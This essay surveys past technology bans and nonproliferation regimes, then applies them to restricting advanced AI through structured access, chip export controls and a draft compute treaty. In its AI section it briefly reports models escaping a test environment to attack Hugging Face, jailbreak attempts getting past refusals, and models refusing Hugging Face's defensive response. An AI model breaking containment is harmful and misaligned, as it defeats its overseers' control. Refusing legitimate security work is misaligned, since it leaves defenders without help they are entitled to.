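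Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order on 19 June. Countries would sign a ban and destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of it taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council would oversee the agreement, with its permanent members keeping their veto. The United States would therefore have disarmed before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union was not secretly building a bomb. Historians think the Soviet government made the offer for propaganda and did not expect the Americans to accept it.

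A simple calculation shows why the order mattered. Suppose each government assigned 100 points to successful control, zero to an arms race, and −400 to a collapse when that government was most exposed. If *q* is the chance that the other side quits at that moment, joining is worthwhile only when (1 − *q*) × 100 is greater than *q* × 400, which means *q* must be below 20 per cent. If the two sides could split the process into small, equal exchanges, so that neither risked more than 50 points at any time, joining would be worthwhile whenever *q* was below about 67 per cent.

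An equal exchange was hard to design because the United States could rebuild any bombs it gave up, while the Soviet Union had mainly secrets to offer. Once inspectors knew where its factories were, it could not take that information back. The Soviets also had reason to fear how the Americans would use the information, since several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Soviet leaders would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans as preparation for such an attack.

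In public, Baruch argued mainly about the veto. Wallace and other critics considered it irrelevant because, if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules said. Baruch's public emphasis on the veto may have left him little room to compromise on it.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

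Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved international control. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or a Soviet government willing to accept junior status. Their evidence about Soviet thinking is thin, and they warn that this was a single episode that one large shock might have changed.

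The episode is still a warning against expecting the country that leads in a dangerous technology to trade its lead for lasting control. The United States could have offered the most while it alone had the bomb, but its officials also thought the bomb was most useful during that time.

### Nuclear non-proliferation

Later controls on nuclear weapons did not require the countries that had them to disarm first. The UN created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty lets the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals for the time being. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 190 states have joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

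*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) explains why an unequal arrangement can last longer than a universal ban. Powerful states rarely accept limits on their own power, but the few allowed to keep a weapon have a reason to stop others from getting it. They can also promise to defend countries that go without it.

Six countries, if Israel is counted, acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1970, or about one every four years. Since then India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built them, or about one every 14 years. South Africa later dismantled its six bombs. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but nine have them now.

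The treaty is only partly responsible for this. Sandberg thinks non-proliferation has depended more on political pressure than on law, and many countries that could build a bomb have relied on American protection instead. Trager cites critics who argue that the treaty's promise of peaceful technology helped some countries develop weapons they would not otherwise have built.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around the controls for decades. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and led the enrichment programme behind the bombs that the country tested in 1998. From the late 1980s, his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia made some of the parts, and dealers in Dubai shipped them. Many of the components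 and machine tools had ordinary industrial uses, so a customs officer who saw one shipment might have no reason to stop it.

In October 2003, Western authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme two months later, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Despite having plenty of oil money and buying from Khan's network for about six years, Libya had obtained drawings for a bomb but had no working enrichment plant. Khan's customers could buy almost everything they needed, but the undertaking was so large that intelligence agencies had years to notice it.

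Inspectors have done worse against governments that hide their facilities. Iraq had joined the treaty, and the IAEA regularly visited the sites Iraq declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme, parts of which were in buildings close to the ones they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency approved an agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites, but each country decides whether to accept it.

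Discovery does not always lead to enforcement either. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the first warning. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, blames the weakness of the United Nations, which could not apply enough economic and military pressure to make Iraq, Iran and North Korea cooperate. He argues for agencies that can verify compliance and impose sanctions strong enough to compel it, but the countries that would have to create these agencies have resisted inspections themselves. The United States and Russia refused to allow inspections "anytime, anywhere" under their arms reduction treaties of the early 1990s.

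### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest checks of any treaty that bans a whole class of weapons. It came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states, which must declare their stocks and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW (2023) has verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last declared weapon in July 2023, more than a decade after its extended deadline.

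A country can leave weapons out of its declaration, as Syria did. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under Western pressure over alleged gas attacks, and said it had chemical weapons at 26 locations. Its government went on using poison gas, and in 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* records that more than 100 other sites may have been part of the programme. According to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets in May 2026, after the government that hid them had fallen and its successor had opened the sites. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August.

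Members can also ask for a surprise inspection of another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. The inspectors are good at confirming that a cooperative government has destroyed what it declared, but they were much less able to find what an uncooperative one concealed. The loss of voting rights was a mild penalty for gassing civilians. Punishing a great power is harder still. In its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government accused Russia of repeatedly violating the convention and asked, in response, that Russia be kept off the OPCW's executive council.

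The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Trager suggests that it differs from the Chemical Weapons Convention because governments expected chemical weapons to be more effective on the battlefield than biological ones, and so cared more about whether their rivals had them.

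The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to be civilian. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Hughes says its scientists explored combining strains of anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible.

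Most of the proof that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention came from people who had worked in the weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation that year, 17 years after the convention had come into force.

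The Soviet programme was enormous, but its size did not expose it, because a plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines, and outsiders could not go in. Sandberg's point about facilities therefore needs qualifying, since large ones help enforcement only if they look different from legitimate ones or if somebody has the right to inspect them.

In the 1990s, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. The Bush administration rejected the draft in 2001, and Hughes mentions concerns about protecting biotechnology companies' commercial secrets and the secrecy of American biodefence work. Those concerns were self-interested, but defenders do have to study dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines and detectors. A complete ban would therefore lengthen the protection gap, while a partial ban gives violators an excuse for having the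 pathogens.

Trager argues that the biological and chemical weapons conventions are valuable even when states violate them. Only Syria has recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and no scientist can openly admit to developing them. A government that has to hide its programme can't easily recruit abroad, publish results or threaten anyone with the weapon. Trager thinks this has probably made such weapons much less important in world affairs, though he concedes that nobody can know which weapons states would have built without the conventions. He may well be right about wars between states, but a hidden programme can still release pathogens by accident, as the Soviet Union's did.

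### Bans that few people want to break

In October 1995, governments agreed to ban blinding lasers, weapons designed to destroy eyesight permanently, before any army had used them on a battlefield. The ban came into force in July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross said that production had appeared imminent, and that this was the first time since the prohibition of exploding bullets in 1868 that a weapon of military interest had been banned before it was used.

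The ban on blinding lasers provides for no inspections, and a laser is small enough to hide in a vehicle. Sandberg nevertheless finds that most states have supported the ban and that interest in the weapons seems low. Some states have developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily or blind sensors, which may partly get around the ban. States gave up a weapon that few commanders needed, since an army that can dazzle or shoot an enemy soldier gains little from blinding him permanently.

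*Human reproductive cloning* would produce a child with the same genes as an existing person. Most countries condemned or banned it after scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. There is no binding worldwide ban, and the work would need only a laboratory and a fertility clinic. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby, but it never provided evidence. Chinese scientists announced the birth of cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggests cloning a person is not far beyond existing methods. Sandberg attributes the success of the bans simply to very low demand, since most people who want children have easier and safer ways to have them.

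An ordinary ban is easy to enforce when demand is low, because few people try to break it and a few violations do little harm. If one clinic cloned a baby, most people would still regard the ban on human cloning as a success. Low demand would not be enough for a ban on a weapon that a single member of the apocalyptic residual could use to cause a catastrophe.

### Encryption and the people who obey bans

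In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and the government restricted its export for fear that criminals and foreign states would use it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The federal government investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. By then a publisher had printed the program's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover books, so people abroad could buy it and scan the code back into a computer.

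The rules had more effect on companies. Software firms sold foreign customers web browsers with 40-bit encryption keys. There are about 1.1 trillion such keys (2⁴⁰), few enough that in 1997 a graduate student with about 250 computers found one in three and a half hours. The same firms could sell browsers with 128-bit keys at home, and there are about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many of those keys. The government relaxed most of the restrictions in January 2000.

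For several years, the controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products, but anyone determined to get it could. They also left a weakness that attackers could exploit. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted short keys designed for the old export rules. Software is an extreme case because copying it costs almost nothing. Export controls are more likely to work on physical goods, which is one reason the American controls on AI concentrate on chips.

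Sandberg argues more broadly that bans affect research and commerce more than the technologies. Researchers work openly and depend on grants and reputation, and businesses avoid legal uncertainty, but criminals have already decided to break the law. Decades of drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research on the banned drugs, but use remained widespread, and criminals found new ways to synthesise fentanyl and designed new drugs that the law did not yet cover.

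If a ban mainly stops law-abiding researchers, that is a serious problem for the strategy, because those researchers might also develop the protection. The problem is worst where anyone can work on the technology cheaply in private. If the work needs a large organisation, most of the people capable of it are likely to be law-abiding, and restricting them may be almost as good as restricting everyone.

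Authorities can sometimes avoid chasing users by controlling something the users all need. A 2006 US law stopped American banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. Some gamblers found ways around it, but it kept a large online industry from growing around American customers. Patent secrecy orders work similarly, taking effect when an inventor asks the government for legal protection. Sandberg finds that these orders have kept inventions out of the public domain and reduced later work on them, even after officials lifted the orders.

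### Restraint that leaves little trace

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the researcher Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, argues that people are too pessimistic about arms control because they remember its failures more readily than the weapons nobody built. Between 31 and 38 countries, depending on how one counts, have pursued or considered nuclear weapons programmes, and most gave up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. The physicist Edward Teller planned 10-gigaton bombs, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built them.

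Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint and says that many need further study. Some governments held back because they worried about risks, treaties or their international standing, while others ran out of money, changed their priorities or got caught up in disputes between departments. Some of the examples are doubtful as evidence of restraint. Maas says that electric cars lost ground in the early 20th century partly because buyers saw petrol engines as more masculine, but batteries also compared poorly with petrol until recently. Cases where people gave up a technology because it worked badly are weak evidence about whether a government could stop one that worked well.

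Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to separate, but replies that observers also make the opposite mistake. When a state gives up a promising weapon, they tend to assume it could never have worked. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect from national interests alone. The conditions he finds favourable to restraint resemble Sandberg's. Restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, and when the public disliked it.

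AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks for cases in which people had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back. Rick Korzekwa, its author, uses case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He estimates the value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, and thinks social norms were a large part of the reason people held back, particularly where enforceable rules supported those norms. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked its standing in medicine as well as a fine.

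Restrictions can also reinforce themselves by keeping a technology expensive, which leaves regulators with less to enforce. Korzekwa reports that safety rules made American nuclear plants about ten times more expensive to build, so companies built fewer and had less chance to learn how to cut costs. If each doubling of output lowers the price by 20 per cent, as it has for solar modules, a restriction that prevents three doublings leaves the price almost twice as high as it would otherwise be.

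Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone was tempted to deploy geoengineering. Society might gain trillions of dollars from it, but no company could collect most of that money, and he doesn't find the lack of deployment surprising given how much harm climate change has done so far. The norms against geoengineering may also be fragile. Scientists largely avoided research on it until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

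Restrictions on challenge trials may have delayed a protective technology, which is another problem for the strategy. Korzekwa thinks the trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Regulators expect blame if they approve something harmful and little credit if they approve something useful, so they have a strong incentive to refuse. That incentive makes restrictions easier to sustain, but it applies to protective technologies too.

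Secret violations could bias the record in the other direction. Until the first Soviet defector spoke, a list of proven breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention would have left out the Soviet programme, the largest of them. Suppose investigators know of five secret weapons programmes. If they usually find half of such programmes, there are probably about ten in all, but if they find only one in ten, there are probably about 50. Nobody knows what fraction they find, because measuring it would require knowing about the programmes they missed.

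A control can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. Suppose each country with nuclear weapons has an independent 0.1 per cent chance a year of starting a nuclear war. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 36 per cent with nine of these countries and about 71 per cent with 25. On those assumptions, the efforts that kept the number down have been very valuable, even though they failed to stop Pakistan or North Korea from getting nuclear weapons.

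How far this carries over depends on how much damage one breach can do. AI Impacts notes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear power stations were about twice as dangerous as one. Korzekwa argues that if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a regime as strict and successful as the one for nuclear power would still be inadequate.

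## Restricting advanced AI as a present test

Companies and governments already restrict access to advanced AI, and these restrictions test premises 4 and 5, that authorities can keep a dangerous technology from everyone unauthorised and can continue to do so until protection is in place. Nobody has shown that an existing AI system could destroy civilization. Most of the restrictions in force in 2026 concern computer hacking, and the world could recover if they failed. They are still useful evidence because customers cannot get past them just by paying, and researchers can measure how long they remain effective.

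### Chips, training runs, weights and services

Developers train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The developer can keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet, or publish them, creating an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run. Authorities can intervene at four points.

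| Point of control | How visible it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | High when new, because only a few companies can make them | Buyers can resell them, or rent them out to people in other countries |
| Large training runs | Fairly high, because the biggest data centres use as much electricity as a city | Smaller runs look like ordinary computing |
| Model weights | Very low, because they are a file that fits on a portable drive | Nobody can recall a copy |
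| Use through a service | High for the provider, which sees accounts and requests | It covers only that provider's customers |

Chips and data centres resemble uranium enrichment plants, which inspectors can find and count. Model weights are more like the encryption software that spread around the world in the 1990s despite American export rules.

None of these controls stops a rich person from becoming a developer. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training the model took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later. Both estimates are speculative. Musk did not need a licence from the American government to train Grok 4, so the need for permission was hardly a barrier for a billionaire in the United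 States.

### Structured access

Structured access means letting people use an AI system through a controlled service, without giving them the system itself. Toby Shevlane set out the idea in *Structured Access* (2022) as an alternative to publishing a model. It works much like Bostrom's plan for DNA synthesis. An AI provider can check who its customers are, monitor their requests, close their accounts and withdraw the model altogether.

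OpenAI used structured access for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety rules. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model soon but to limit its most advanced cyber features at first to a small group of testers. The testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations (Forlini, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026). More defenders are to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

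This restriction depends on who the customer is, and nobody can get round it by paying more. Customers who do not qualify get a version that should refuse to help with attacks. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past the model's refusals, which is why OpenAI also uses automated filters and monitors accounts.

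Anthropic, a rival developer, had already divided its customers in a similar way. It gave its Mythos model to a select group and later released Fable, which has more safety filters, for general use. The two models have the same underlying capabilities, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

DW reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Officials feared that hostile users could get past the models' safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company suspended access for everyone. Late in the month the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and it lifted the remaining controls on 30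 June.

A government can evidently switch off an AI service worldwide within days, which it could never do with a published model. But an order aimed at hostile foreigners also took the models away from every hospital and bank that used them to look for security flaws.

Even well-aimed restrictions can hinder defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the attack, but they refused, so the company used an open-weight Chinese model instead. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it would like, at least at first.

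Structured access would not have prevented the attack itself, because no unauthorised user was involved and the models were still inside the company that had built them. For dangers of this kind, access restrictions can at most limit how many companies have such models. Beyond that, safety depends on how carefully those companies test them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Refusing a customer access to a closed model achieves little once someone releases the weights of an equally capable one. The lag between the best closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of how long such a restriction stays effective.

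Epoch AI measured this lag for general ability, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available on the day in question. On average, that date was four months earlier. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

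Scores differed by an average of 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag can therefore look twice as long when measured against a single company's progress. Epoch AI gives two reasons why its own figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, possibly because their developers work harder to score well on public tests, and leading companies do not always release their best models.

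In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with that of closed models. The comparison included 70 short tasks, some of which would normally need a specialist with ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

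AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats this as weaker evidence, because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results do not show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

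On these results, open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Other evaluations suggest that the gap is still large. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that the British and American bodies later found the same of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, although it did better than GLM-5.2. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on an index of cyber capability in October 2026.

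These studies use different tests, and an average can hide a sudden jump. AISI warns that its results do not show how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest advances in hacking it has seen. But every estimate is shorter than a year. A restriction that had to cover a 30-year protection gap would need to last about 50 times as long as seven months, the top of AISI's range.

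The interval also can't be restored once it ends, because the developer can't withdraw an open-weight model, and people can remove its safeguards, copy it and run it on private computers that nobody monitors. But open weights let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and do some kinds of safety research, so a ban would have real drawbacks.

### Falling costs

If nobody published any weights, anyone who wanted a model with a particular capability would have to train one. Training would still get cheaper, because chips improve and developers learn to get the same result with less computation. If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes ln(*C*₀/*C*₁) ÷ ln *r* years to drop from *C*₀ to *C*₁. A cost of $100 million therefore drops to $1 million in about 4.2 years if it falls threefold a year, and in about 2.6 years if it falls sixfold.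 By Shovelain and Turchin's rule for how many people can pay a given price, about 1,500 times as many could afford it by then.

Nobody knows the rate with much confidence. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a hundredfold fall takes about 4.4 years, and the interval gives a range of 2.8 to 7.8 years. If chips also get cheaper, the cost will fall a hundredfold sooner.

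Individual cases can differ widely from the average. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, within two points of GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and took roughly 11 times as much computation to train. This comparison is not a reliable measure of how fast the computation needed to match a model falls, because the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and later developers can learn from published research and sometimes train their models on the output of better ones.

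Publishing a model's weights matters more than any of these rates, because someone who downloads them pays nothing for training. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for each of the closed models. If a single capable developer publishes its weights, a price barrier that might have lasted four years can disappear in four months. The unilateralist's curse applies here too. If ten developers have the capability, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of deciding that publication is safe, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one publishes.

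### What to do with the time

The short interval has led to a dispute over whether governments should try to lengthen it or concentrate on preparing for its end.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists, much as governments keep fissile material from them. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect their models' weights against theft, and AI services would block dangerous requests. They do not expect these measures to restrain rival great powers, so for those they rely on deterrence, with each state threatening to sabotage any project that could give another state control of the world.

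Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, disagrees in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). Because a given capability keeps getting cheaper, authorities would have to control ever smaller amounts of computing, until they were watching ordinary businesses and private individuals. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and thinks governments should spend it strengthening defences. For example, if AI is about to make biological weapons easier to produce, they could improve DNA screening and outbreak detection.

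In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that non-proliferation is hard to enforce and makes society more fragile, because it leaves a few companies in control and everyone dependent on their safeguards. They prefer resilience, which means many separate defences that limit the damage no matter who has the technology. For example, an AI model's safeguards often can't detect whether a marketing email will be used for fraud, but an email provider can still filter out fraudulent messages.

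Toner's proposal is closer to non-proliferation than its title suggests. The buffer exists partly because leading developers keep their weights private, and defenders benefit from it most if they get the new capability first. OpenAI's plan for Astra follows this logic.

How much an extra month helps depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they fix 20 per cent of the remaining serious flaws in important software every month. About 41 per cent of the flaws would be left after four months, and 11 per cent after ten. If the lag in hacking shortened from ten months to four, attackers would therefore find nearly four times as many flaws still open. Defenders could make up the difference by fixing about 43 per cent of the remaining flaws a month, which would be difficult but is at least within their control.

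In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received the update. Firefox's developers can shorten that delay without any restriction on AI. Hospitals and small companies, which often leave old software in place for years, will find it harder to adapt.

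Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because criminals can change their tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Each argument may hold for different organisations.

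Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and repair. It protects much less against an engineered pathogen, because vaccines, better ventilation and new screening laws usually take longer than seven months. If an AI model ever allowed an amateur to make such a pathogen, the case for keeping the model closed would be far stronger than it is for hacking. Keeping it closed would also be harder, since the restriction would have to last for years. AISI's measurements cover only hacking, so the lag in biology could be shorter or longer.

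### Export controls on chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, mainly to preserve an American lead. The controls are also the largest attempt so far to limit access to AI by restricting a physical product.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it.

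Fortune (2026) reported in March that American prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting AI servers to China. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that, under the alleged arrangement, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that about $510 million worth went to China within three weeks in 2025. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

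If the allegation is true, that one diversion was large enough to matter. Assuming a server with eight chips costs $400,000, $510 million buys about 10,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which Epoch AI puts at 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, in about four weeks. The developer would need more computing for experiments, but far less than the total that American companies have.

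Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. A rule issued on 16 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) explains that foreign data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify the end users. Exporters also need additional licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

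Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones, because the data centre's operator knows who the customer is and can end the contract in a day. The new rule could therefore weaken control if it leads some Chinese companies to buy smuggled chips instead of renting, although smuggling is slower and riskier.

The government has not enforced the controls consistently. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary complained that the department had been late to restrict exports to the company. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trade policy has also changed the controls. In April 2025 the government blocked sales of the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, but within months it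 agreed to allow them again.

After four years of controls, Chinese companies produce the leading open-weight models and are months behind the American frontier. The controls may have lengthened that lag or caused all of it, but they have not come close to denying China advanced AI. They are better at limiting quantity, such as how many large models a company can train or how many customers it can serve. Limiting quantity is of little use against a danger that needs only one copy of a model.

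### A treaty on computation

The most detailed proposal for global control comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it with anything like present methods. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervises those above 10²². Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered, monitored facility.

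The cap is strict. Epoch AI's estimates put the training compute of V4-Pro at nearly ten times the cap and that of GPT-5 at about 66 times. Even Qwen2.5-14B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024, took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train anything comparable from scratch.

The verification scheme starts with chips because they are hard to make and few companies produce them. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to registered data centres, locate as many existing chips as they could, and check how the data centres were using them. Governments would also rely on their intelligence services and on protected whistleblowers.

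Sixteen chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a single hidden cluster of that size poses little threat. With 1,600 chips, it would take about 18 days. Inspectors therefore need to detect hidden collections of hundreds or thousands of chips, and the smuggling estimates suggest that this would be difficult for chips already sold.

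A fixed cap also becomes less effective as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could train a model as capable as GPT-5 within the cap after about 3.8 years, or after about 2.3 years if it falls sixfold a year. The draft therefore also forbids research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the draft's weakest point, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of that research, and their work would be much easier to hide than the Soviet biological weapons programme was.

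MIRI's team thinks the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but accepts that advances in AI could undermine the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, rejects this approach. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues that governments would either reject global controls on AI or evade them, as they have evaded arms treaties, and that the surveillance needed to enforce them would itself be dangerous. He prefers flexible standards, existing law and continuing discussion between countries.

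The record of export controls supports Thierer's concern about evasion. But a treaty that some members break can still lower the risk, as the limited spread of nuclear weapons suggests. Inspectors also have more to look for with chips than they had with biological weapons. Thierer's argument is strongest if one secret project could cause a catastrophe, because evasion would defeat the purpose of the treaty, but flexible standards would not help in that case either.

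### "Pacing the Frontier"

By the summer of 2026 many people inside the AI companies also wanted governments to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

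More than 1,200 AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means of controlling how fast automated AI research advances. They worried that AI systems would soon take over the work of designing their successors, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted the option of a slowdown that an outside body could verify and that bound every company at once (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

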